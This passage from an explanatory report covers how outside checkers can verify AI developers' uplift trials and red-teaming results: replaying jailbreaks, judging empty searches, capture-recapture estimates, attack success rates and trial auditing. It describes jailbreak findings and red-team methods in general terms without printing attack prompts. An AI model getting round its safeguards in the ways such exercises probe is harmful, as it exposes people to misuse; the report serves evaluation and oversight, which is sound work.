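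Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties the experts described into nine kinds and rated how specific each is to language models. They rated only one, changes to the model during the study, as new with these systems. They rated four as familiar from other trials, but said the usual remedies don't solve them: choosing a comparison group, differences in people's skill with AI, leakage of AI into the comparison group, and the effect of participants' expectations. The other four, including recruitment and documentation, are old problems that language models make worse. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but they help a checker see which problems other fields already know how to handle.

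#### The model

Hong and colleagues' participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and could switch between models freely. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Repeating the trial exactly would require all of those models, without their safety classifiers, introduced in the same order. Most users had moved on to newer models long before the results appeared in February 2026, which makes an exact repeat both harder and less useful.

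One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model planned for a cybersecurity study began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches every participant at once, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. If the change reaches only some participants, people in the same group no longer get the same help.

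#### The comparison group

The internet-only group is getting harder to create. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people still admitted to occasional help from AI. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but more secret AI use would. Suppose AI doubles success from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it with the same benefit. That group's success rate rises to 6%, and the number of people needed per group to detect the difference rises from about 430 to about 720. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where people who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere.

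As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, a comparison group that works without any of it becomes less like the people the developer's claim is about. A checker who repeats a 2025 trial in 2027 must choose between the old comparison, which few people would recognise as normal, and a new one, which would measure a different effect.

People may also refuse to join. A repeat of METR's developer trial would need programmers who agree to do some of their work without AI. Suppose AI now saves half of all eligible programmers 30% of their time and saves the rest nothing. If everyone who benefits declined to take part, the repeat would find no benefit, although the true average saving is 15%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because people decline before anyone is assigned. The checker should ask how many people declined and why, and whether those who joined held back any tasks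 they didn't want to do without AI.

#### The participants

Nobody who completed Active Site's trial could enter a repeat of it, because they would have eight weeks of laboratory experience and the limit is two weeks. The wider population also changes as people gain practice with AI tools. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used these tools might gain little from them, but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A later trial with a similar group of students could therefore find a bigger effect even with the same model.

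Practice doesn't necessarily explain the 2025 result. In the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model spot a problem. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

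#### The experts

Beginners are easy to find in a university city, but many claims about dangerous abilities concern people with training. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because such teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. Researchers also use substitutes to save money. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Researchers studying misuse can only recruit stand-ins for the people who matter most, those who intend harm.

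If a developer has already recruited 30 of the few specialists in a narrow field, a checker may not find 30 more. Reusing the same people wouldn't work, because they have already seen the task. The checker could give them a new task of similar difficulty, but would then have to show that the difficulty is similar.

### The trials in developers' system cards

Developers' own trials are usually much smaller than Active Site's and involve written work rather than lab work. In 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhD-level training write plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, and graders judged none of the plans fully workable. A trial with about 16 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. The biologists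 used several models, so there may have been even fewer people per model.

A small trial is more useful when it finds a large effect than when it finds none. If the developer reports no significant uplift in a trial with 16 people per group, the true effect could still be substantial. The checker should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the level of uplift that would have worried the developer.

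Written plans also leave out the hands-on work. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies test planning or looking up information, and that the few earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. In their own study, participants with AI requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. An expert grader might catch such a mistake in a written plan, but a beginner in the laboratory finds out when the experiment fails.

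System cards often omit details needed to repeat a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it was often hard to tell from such documents whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, excludes human uplift trials, so no equivalent checklist requires these details. The experts didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the share of unpublished trials in the industry could be much higher.

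A checker who is considering a repeat should first ask the developer for:

- the number of people in each group, how the developer recruited them and how many dropped out
- the task as participants saw it, the time they had and what they earned
- what the comparison group could use, and how the developer kept it away from AI
- the exact models, with their tools and safeguards, and the dates of use
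- the scoring guide, and the average and spread of scores in each group

The last item allows the checker to work out how many people a repeat would need before deciding to pay for one.

### What would make repeats possible

Repeating a trial is still worthwhile. Researchers in psychology and medicine also study people who change and can't take part twice, and they repeat one another's studies with new participants. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern in new data. That is a strong reason to repeat influential AI trials. It is also a reason not to accuse a developer of misconduct when one repeat gives a different result.

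Active Site says its method is repeatable and that it is committed to repeating it. METR wants a large trial about every six months that tests several models together, separate from the rush of product releases. METR says adding another model is easy once a team has recruited its participants. That works while the trial is running, but testing a model released after it ends requires new participants.

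Several of the experts' proposals would make the second trial more like the first. The most important is for developers to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, with controlled access to versions that lack safeguards. A change in the model could then no longer explain a different result, but the public's growing skill with AI still could. Developers would also have to maintain old models that few customers want.

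A frozen model would be most useful in a trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with the old model and one with a current model. The first two groups would repeat the original comparison, and the third would show how much the newer model adds. Without the old model, a checker who found a larger effect in 2027 couldn't tell whether the models had improved or the first trial had underestimated the effect by chance. Adding the third group would increase the number of participants by half.

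Shared task libraries would let organisations split the cost of designing and piloting tasks, and researchers planning later trials would know roughly how many beginners succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues lacked that figure, so their trial was too small to reliably detect the effect they were looking for. The next team can start from the 6.6% success rate without AI in that trial. However, shared tasks could end up in AI training data, and future participants could see them beforehand.

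If researchers agreed on exactly what the group without AI may use, including whether search summaries count as AI, they could pool trials that use the same tasks. Six trials of Active Site's size would supply the 430 people per group needed to detect a doubling. At two trials a year, that would take three years, and each trial would probably test different models. The pooled figure would describe the general effect of leading models over that period, but couldn't confirm a claim about any one of them.

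Some checkers may not need to recruit participants. One expert suggested using staggered releases, in which a company gives a new product to some customers or regions first for practical reasons. If the order is unrelated to users' ability, the later groups serve as a comparison. This could suit claims about office work or programming, but it can't test whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

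### Describing what people do

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial run by staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, as did one without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the model would occur about 26% of the time.

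After this pilot, they argued that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend breaking the work into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, and recording in detail what people do and where they get stuck. They observed, for example, that an early version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

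The study also shows why a description needs careful records. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what beginners can do alone. The paper gives the internet-only group's total after two attempts as three out of five, but the text describes only two successes, one on each attempt. With groups this small, one person changes the rate from 40% to 60%.

Hong and colleagues' data partly support the case for detailed description. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. The final pass rates did not show this pattern. The 21 results are far from independent, since all the steps involved the same people and nobody reached a late step without passing the earlier ones. But a repeat trial could check for the same pattern.

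A developer's claim that a model stays below a danger threshold is about how much the model helps, so it has to be tested as well as described. A repeat trial can do both. Its organisers can state beforehand at which steps they expect the AI group to do better and by how much, then measure every step. Detecting a difference at the early steps, which many people pass, takes far fewer participants than at the final one. Even a trial of 150 people could show whether AI helps beginners at the same steps as before, though it would still provide little evidence about how many reach the end.

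## What can be repeated in expert red-teaming

The invented developer reports that its dozen specialists found a way through the model's safeguards and, in two weeks, found nothing else serious. A checker can confirm the attack by sending it to the model again, often within minutes, as long as the same model and safeguards still exist. Nobody can repeat the search that way, because its results depended on who was searching, for how long and with what access, and a second team would try different things.

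### Replaying a found failure

To replay an exchange, a checker needs its complete record, the model version and settings, the harness and a list of the active safeguards. The list matters because a developer may switch off some filters for testers, and an attack that worked for the specialists could then fail through an ordinary customer account.

One failed replay is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If an attack works on a third of attempts, a single replay will fail two times in three, but ten replays will all fail less than 2% of the time. For an attack that works once in 100 attempts, the checker would need about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. The developer should therefore report the number of failed attempts along with the successful one.

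Long exchanges are harder to replay because the model's replies will differ from the recorded ones, so the specialists' later messages may no longer make sense. If the developer's interface allows it, the checker can submit the saved exchange unchanged and ask only for the final reply, though this tests only the last step.

An attack that works again is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence as one divided by the procedure's false-alarm rate. If a procedure wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, one reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can produce the output by a factor of 100. Unsuccessful attempts barely change those odds, because a model that very rarely produces the output would usually pass the test too.

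### After the developer patches the failure

Developers have good reason to fix a serious failure before publishing it, so the attack may no longer work when an outside checker tries it. The checker then needs the original version of the model and its safeguards, or a witness who saw the attack succeed.

| Original version | Patched version | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The failure was real, and the patch blocks at least this form of it |
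| Attack works | Attack works | The failure was real, and the patch doesn't fix it |
| Attack fails many times | Attack fails | Nobody has confirmed the failure; the record may be incomplete |
| No longer available | Attack fails | The replay gives no information about the original finding |

A useful witness is independent of the developer, watches the replay before and after the patch, and records the date, the version and the number of attempts. An outside team that finds the failure itself can also be the witness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final set-up worked, so the repair had no independent witness.

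A successful check of the patch covers only the recorded attack. The developer may have blocked that exact wording and left the underlying weakness in place. The checker can test for this with reworded versions, but that is a small new search. The four industry practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) also wanted to know whether successful attacks could be reproduced after a fix, and how much the testers had covered.

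### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the invented developer asks its twelve specialists to attack the patched model, and this time they find nothing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common flaw in safety reasoning is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A search that finds nothing can still be good evidence if the checker knows how likely the searchers were to find an existing problem.

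A checker first needs to know how many independent searches took place. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the messages aren't independent. An independent trial starts from the beginning with a different person and no shared notes. Suppose the twelve specialists found no failure. If they worked as a team, they ran one trial, and the chance that a similar team would find a failure is below 95%, with 95% confidence, which rules out almost nothing. If they worked separately, they ran twelve trials, and the limit for another such specialist is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

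The checker also needs two rates: how often the team finds a serious failure in a model that has a serious weakness, and how often it reports one in a model whose risk is acceptable. Kaur uses invented figures to show why both matter. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%, and the checker starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be weak or acceptable. If the team then finds no serious failure, the probability that the model is acceptable rises to 90%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the same result raises it only to 60%, because the team reports serious failures in acceptable models almost as often as in weak ones.

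To estimate the team's success rate, the evaluator can have it attack a model with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them. The control may also overstate the team's success rate, because a team that finds every planted weakness in a model's safeguards may still miss most of the real ones. Software engineers tried something similar in the 1970s, planting artificial defects in programs to see how many the testers caught. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

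### How much depends on the searchers

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so for the strongest models the time its experts needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. When it compared two models released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on the later one. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The time also varies by topic. Davies put it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

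These times help a checker judge a search that found nothing. Suppose a team has the same chance of success every hour and needs 7 hours on average to find a jailbreak. It will find nothing in 2 hours about 75% of the time, and nothing in 20 hours about 6% of the time. A less skilled team that averages 21 hours will find nothing in 20 hours about 39% of the time. A developer that reports "20 hours of expert red-teaming, no jailbreak" has therefore left out the most important fact, which is how long the same people take to jailbreak a model known to be weak.

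The number of hours spent on red-teaming can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic paid people to attack its safeguards and received 113 reports of jailbreaks. To estimate the total hours, the researchers divided the programme into short blocks of time, counted the blocks in which participants sent queries, and multiplied by the length of a block. They chose the block length that gave the closest match to the hours participants reported in a survey. They acknowledge that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the total too high.

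Counts of findings are even harder to interpret. AISI reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan on AI agents found 62,000. The exercises covered different systems, so the counts can't show which developers had better safeguards.

When a red team finds nothing, readers need to know what kind of attacker it imitated, which safeguards were active, how it worked and how much effort it could put in. OpenAI recommends reporting all of these for tests of safeguards. It also warns that too large a budget can overstate a problem, because real attackers may have fewer resources.

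The best evidence on differences between teams would come from several expert teams attacking the same model independently, but little such evidence seems to be public. Park and colleagues ran a related experiment on a shopping assistant with 71 testers, who were not divided into teams. Each tester worked once without AI help and once with it, and the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Changing only the tools therefore more than tripled the same people's success rate on the same kind of system.

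### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams do test the same model, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of failures. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 12 failures, a second finds 10, and 4 are common to both. The second team found a third of the failures the first team found. If its 10 findings are also a third of all failures, the total is 30. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two teams' counts and *m* is the overlap. The teams found 18 different failures between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

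*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in war, states four assumptions. For red-teaming, they mean that:

- the developer changes nothing between the two searches
- every failure is equally easy to find
- one team's finding a failure makes the other no more or less likely to find it
- the checker correctly identifies which findings are the same failure

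Red-teaming strains all four assumptions, but those about ease of discovery and independence cause the most trouble. Teams that use the same tools and have read the same papers will tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 16 easy failures and 100 hard ones. Each team finds 8 of the easy ones, with 4 in common. One team also finds 4 hard failures and the other finds 2, with none in common. The counts are again 12, 10 and 4, so the formula again gives 30, but the true total is 116.

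If the teams divide the work, the estimate is too high instead. If one tests biological questions and the other cybersecurity, their findings may barely overlap, and the formula then gives a huge number, or no answer if nothing overlaps. The checker should ask whether the teams coordinated and whether the second team had read the first team's findings.

Chance adds further error even if every assumption holds. With a true total of 30, the overlap would fall between 2 and 6 about 95% of the time, giving an estimate between 20 and 60. How the checker matches findings matters just as much. If the checker decides that two of the four shared findings are really different failures, the estimate doubles to 60.

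The method's record in software suggests that it underestimates more often than it overestimates. In 1992, researchers introduced it to software inspection, in which several people read a document and look for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most of the engineering research had evaluated the method and that there was little experience of applying it. Briand and colleagues tested several versions on NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents whose defects were already known. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam)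 also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions.

Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different defects found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one of the *k* inspectors found. If four red teams found 24 different failures and 14 of those came from a single team each, the estimate is 24 + 14 × 3/4, or about 35. Two teams are too few for a reliable figure. If both searched the same areas with similar methods, the checker should treat 30 as a rough minimum and shouldn't report that exactly 12 failures remain.

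### Attack success rates that don't compare

Some developers and researchers summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced harmful output. A developer's 5% and an outside team's 30% may measure different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

As with agentic tasks, red-teaming studies may count attempts differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% came from sampling 392 answers to each harmful request and scoring the one that looked most harmful, while the 31% came from sampling one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two percentages can't show which method works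 better.

Harm rates can also differ in whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

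Some of the requests may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another study had used to test OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that correctly answers the harmless requests gets a worse score.

Graders cause the least visible differences. If *a* is the true attack success rate, the expected reported rate is *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of successful attacks the grader catches and *f* is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, *c* is 76% and *f* is 16% on one system, and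 *c* is 90% and *f* is 30% on the other. The checker therefore needs *c* and *f* for each system, not just the grader's overall accuracy.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters by running eight automated graders on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from one model, one grader gave an attack success rate of 1.9%, another gave 7.7%, and a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Those two graders also disagreed on whether this model or a second one was easier to attack, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

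Across both models, all eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the annotator had identified. A checker who has the saved outputs can run several graders and have people read mainly the answers on which the graders disagree. The developer should also supply its written definition of harm. Many researchers don't have one. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and 5 developed their own.

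### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, software sends the attacks and grades the responses. The simplest kind uses a fixed set of saved attacks, which a checker can rerun like a question set. Running them on each new version of a model also shows whether an old failure has come back. A more flexible kind has a language model write new attacks and adapt them to the replies. A checker can repeat that procedure with the same attacking model, budget and grader, but each run will produce different attacks. Running ten independent searches is far easier with software than with human experts, because software needs no rest and can start each search without memory of earlier ones.

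A large run with no successful attacks can rule out common failures. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence against rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would go unseen in 520 attempts about 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 3,000 attempts.

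Similar attacks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual correction is to divide the number of attacks by 1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*, where *g* is the size of each group of similar attacks and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 attacks provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. A developer who generates thousands of variations on a few ideas may have tested much less than a reader would assume from the total.

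A bigger budget doesn't help with failures that the software doesn't test for. Park and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that fully automated systems miss harms specific to a field and may share the blind spots of the models they test. They also have trouble judging whether an output is harmful in context. In a shop, for instance, that can depend on the product's condition, the platform's rules and what the customer will do with the answer. A human expert in the field may notice a dangerous answer that no category in the grader covers.

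Combining people with software keeps some of that judgement, but the software can also influence the testers. In Park and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions exposed testers to new kinds of attack but sometimes narrowed what they tried next. Testers also often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. The checker should therefore have a person who hasn't seen those verdicts judge a random sample of the attacks, as with automated reviews of transcripts.

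## Checking the conduct and data of a test that cannot be repeated

A checker who can't repeat a test can still examine how the developer planned it, ran it and analysed the results. For the invented developer's volunteer trial and two weeks of red-teaming, the checker should start before the first session, because some of the most useful records can't be created afterwards. A checker who starts later has to rely on whatever records the developer kept.

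### Before the test

A registered protocol is a dated plan that researchers deposit with a public registry or a third party before a trial starts. It should name the main outcome, the number of participants, the grounds for excluding anyone and the rule for when to stop the trial. Without a registered protocol, a developer can choose these after seeing the data. If a trial measures five unrelated outcomes and AI affects none of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. If the researchers test for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find it, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

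A developer may also want its trial to find no uplift, because that result supports releasing the model. The plan should therefore state which result would change the developer's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard, gives full credit on this point only if the developer says whether it registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In its invented example, a developer tells two government institutes beforehand about five warning signs, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. One of the signs is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for beginners.

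The checker should work out whether the trial is big enough to test such a threshold. With 16 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 35 percentage points. If the model really raised beginners' success rate by 30 points, the result would still fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time.

Registration also lets a checker see how a study's plan changed. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 beginners with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the main tasks. They registered their design before the participants started, and a detailed analysis plan later, while they still didn't know who was in which group. They first planned to use a z-test, an approximation that works badly when few people succeed, but replaced it with an exact test in the later plan. They also relaxed several success thresholds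 before they learned the groups, so they couldn't have picked thresholds that favoured one side, as long as the blinding held.

A plan helps only if someone compares it with the published result. It also can't show that a developer registered three trials and reported only one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* rates registration as weak protection against selective reporting when the outcomes aren't disclosed.

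A checker can also verify the random assignment if the researchers prepare for it. Hong and colleagues took their random numbers from a public beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes new numbers at regular intervals. They registered in advance which times they would use, and later released the program that turned the numbers into group assignments. Nobody could have predicted the numbers, and anyone with the participant list can run the program and compare the groups. The order of the list has to be final before the chosen time, or someone could reorder the names to put the strongest candidates in the preferred group.

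The plan should record the model's dated version, system prompt, tools and active safeguards, and the developer should keep them unchanged until the trial ends. To catch changes made without a new version name, the checker can write a fixed set of prompts, including some borderline ones, for staff to send every morning. A jump in refusals would reveal an update, but a subtler change might not show.

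A red-teaming plan should fix the scope and the hours. Twelve specialists working eight hours a day for ten days have 960 hours. If the plan gives 300 of them to biological misuse and the time log shows 40, the developer can't present a lack of biological findings as the result of two weeks' work. Fixing the hours also prevents the developer from ending the search early, before failures turn up. The specialists should be free to follow unexpected leads outside the scope if they log the time. The plan and time log don't show how good the specialists are at finding failures, which has to be tested on a model with a known weakness.

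### While the test is running

No published account of an AI uplift trial or an expert red-teaming exercise seems to describe an outsider checking in person how the organisers ran it. When outside teams do red-teaming, they are the testers. The nearest case among uplift trials is the Los Alamos pilot, where Romero-Severson and colleagues had observers watch ten participants working separately. The observers were there to keep participants safe and learn where they got stuck, not to check the researchers. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which an outside observer should never do.

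Hong and colleagues gave some of the checking to people outside the research team. A statistician assigned the groups, and a three-member committee that didn't know the assignments used attendance logs and completion times to decide who had followed the programme closely enough to count in a secondary analysis. Both jobs relied on records and didn't require anyone to watch a session.

An observer can catch things that leave no record, such as a staff member dropping a hint or a participant reading a neighbour's screen. McCaslin and colleagues list the risk that one person in a shared laboratory contaminates a work hood and spoils other people's samples. At a red-teaming exercise, an observer would notice if the developer's staff steered the specialists away from a topic, or if nobody wrote down the failed attempts.

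The observer should choose the sessions at random and without notice. In a trial with 39 sessions, an observer who attends eight has a 62% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in four of them. Attending 20 raises that chance to 95%. If the problem occurs in half the sessions, an observer who attends eight will almost certainly see it. These figures assume that people behave normally in front of the observer, which they may not. The observer also won't see what participants do at home.

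Screen and chat logs complement the visits because they cover every session. Hong's participants worked on laptops and phones that the study supplied, and monitoring software recorded which applications they used and for how long. A checker with such logs can search the internet-only group's records for AI sites, and can confirm from the AI group's chats which models answered and how often they refused. Paskov and colleagues report that several experts valued these unusually detailed logs for auditing participants' behaviour afterwards.

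Logs from the study's devices don't record a participant using a chatbot on a private phone in the evening, so the researchers have to ask participants. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty period after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. Some people will still say nothing, so the number who admit it is only a minimum. Other experts wanted to pay people for following the rules, because a bonus for success also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

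The organisers should also keep a dated record of every departure from the protocol, with the reason, who decided and what that person knew about the groups at the time. Hong and colleagues' paper gives much of this information. For instance, it reports that they lowered the amount of DNA participants had to produce from five micrograms to one before anyone had submitted a sample, because the purification kit couldn't yield more. An organiser can leave out an embarrassing entry, so the checker should compare the record with the observer's notes and the logs.

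### After the test

The checker should first ask for a list of every trial the developer started, including pilots and abandoned ones. Suppose a model helps beginners, and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting this. If the developer runs three trials, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find no significant uplift, and the developer could publish only that one. Some trials stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons, so a missing trial isn't necessarily a sign of deceit, but the checker still needs to know that it exists.

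The developer writes the list of trials, so the checker should compare it with records that other people hold, such as ethics board approvals for studies with human participants, advertisements on recruitment platforms, and payments to volunteers. Trials that used only the developer's own employees may leave none of these records.

#### Second graders

The invented developer's volunteers wrote laboratory plans, and people scored them. A grader who knows which plans came from the AI group may score them more generously, or more harshly. Suppose the AI group's plans are really 5 points better out of 100, and scores have a standard deviation of 15. With 40 people in each group, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors and wouldn't be significant. A grader who unconsciously added 5 points to each of the AI group's plans would widen the gap to about three standard errors, which would be significant.

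To check for this, the checker removes the names and group labels, shuffles the 80 plans and gives them to new graders with the original scoring guide. Two graders will rarely agree completely. If they only judge whether each plan would work, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the share of plans on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each grader calls 16 of the 80 plans workable and they agree on 68 plans, *o* is 85%. But *e* is 68%, because both reject most plans, so kappa is only 0.53.

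Removing labels may not hide which group wrote each plan, because text written with a chatbot is often recognizable. The checker can ask each grader to guess the group for every plan. With 80 plans, pure guessing would get about 40 right and rarely more than 49, so a grader who gets 60 right wasn't blind. New graders also can't correct a bad scoring guide, so if the guide gives points for length, even blind graders will score longer plans higher.

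#### Retained samples

Laboratory trials leave physical evidence that another laboratory can test again, though some kinds keep better than others. Purified DNA lasts for years in a freezer, so a second laboratory can sequence it and check whether the participant assembled the right pieces. Hong and colleagues' participants had an outside company sequence their DNA, so the researchers did not produce the key measurement themselves. Cell culture is harder to check because the test was how many cells were alive on the day, and the checker has only the counting machine's readings for that.

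If a laboratory recorded the wrong result for 5% of its samples, a random selection of 60 would include at least one of those errors about 95% of the time. But a retest can't show who made a sample, so a participant who handed in a friend's work would pass again.

A test that cannot be repeated is easier to check if its outcomes are measured objectively. Romero-Severson and colleagues used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to confirm their participants' protein. They advise against outcomes that depend on an observer's opinion, such as "a high yield". Another laboratory can reprocess the instrument's data files even when the sample is gone.

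#### Raw data

A checker can repeat the whole analysis with a de-identified row of data for each participant. Each row should include the participant's group, the sessions attended, every attempt and its measurement, and the answers to the entry and exit surveys. The checker may have to accept broad categories for age and education, because in a small local trial the exact combination of the two could identify somebody.

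Errors at this stage are common. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. It also cites a large project in which other researchers re-analysed published data in their own way. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimates closely matched the originals only 34% of the time. It is therefore normal for a checker's figure to differ somewhat from the developer's, and the checker should look for the choice that explains the difference.

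A table with one row per person would also resolve the inconsistent success count in the Los Alamos pilot. Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code, registration and analysis plan, but their data section doesn't list participant-level data. A checker can still do a fair amount with the published counts.

### Recalculating a published result

Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which takes as given that nine people completed the core tasks and calculates how likely each split between the groups would be if AI made no difference. In that case, every set of nine from the 153 participants is equally likely to be the nine who finished. The chance that exactly *k* of them come from the AI group is C(77, *k*) × C(76, 9 − *k*)/C(153, 9), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

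| Completions in the AI group | Chance if AI made no difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 16.1% |
| 4 (observed) | 25.1% |
| 5 | 25.4% |
| 6 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.2% |

The test is one-sided, for an improvement, so the checker adds up the chances of four or more completions. The total is 0.759, which matches the published P value. A two-sided test, which adds up the chances of every split no more likely than the observed one, gives 0.746.

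The same counts let a checker test whether the researchers' choices mattered. The z-test in their first registration gives a p-value of 0.64, so changing the test didn't change the conclusion. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, as published. A simple textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.83 for that ratio, compared with the published 0.24 to 2.62, which came from a method better suited to small counts. With five completions in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

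A checker can also test the claim that leaving out the four internet-only participants who admitted using AI changes nothing. The counts don't show whether those four had completed the tasks. In the case most favourable to AI, all four had, which leaves one completion among the remaining 72 people. The test then gives a P value of about 0.20, so the claim holds for the main result whether or not those four had completed the tasks.

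The cell-culture result is more fragile, since it passed the usual threshold only among regular attenders. Its P value was 0.025, and the researchers didn't adjust for having tested four tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. The common Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by four, to 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet. Both choices are defensible, and a careful checker would report the result with and without the correction.

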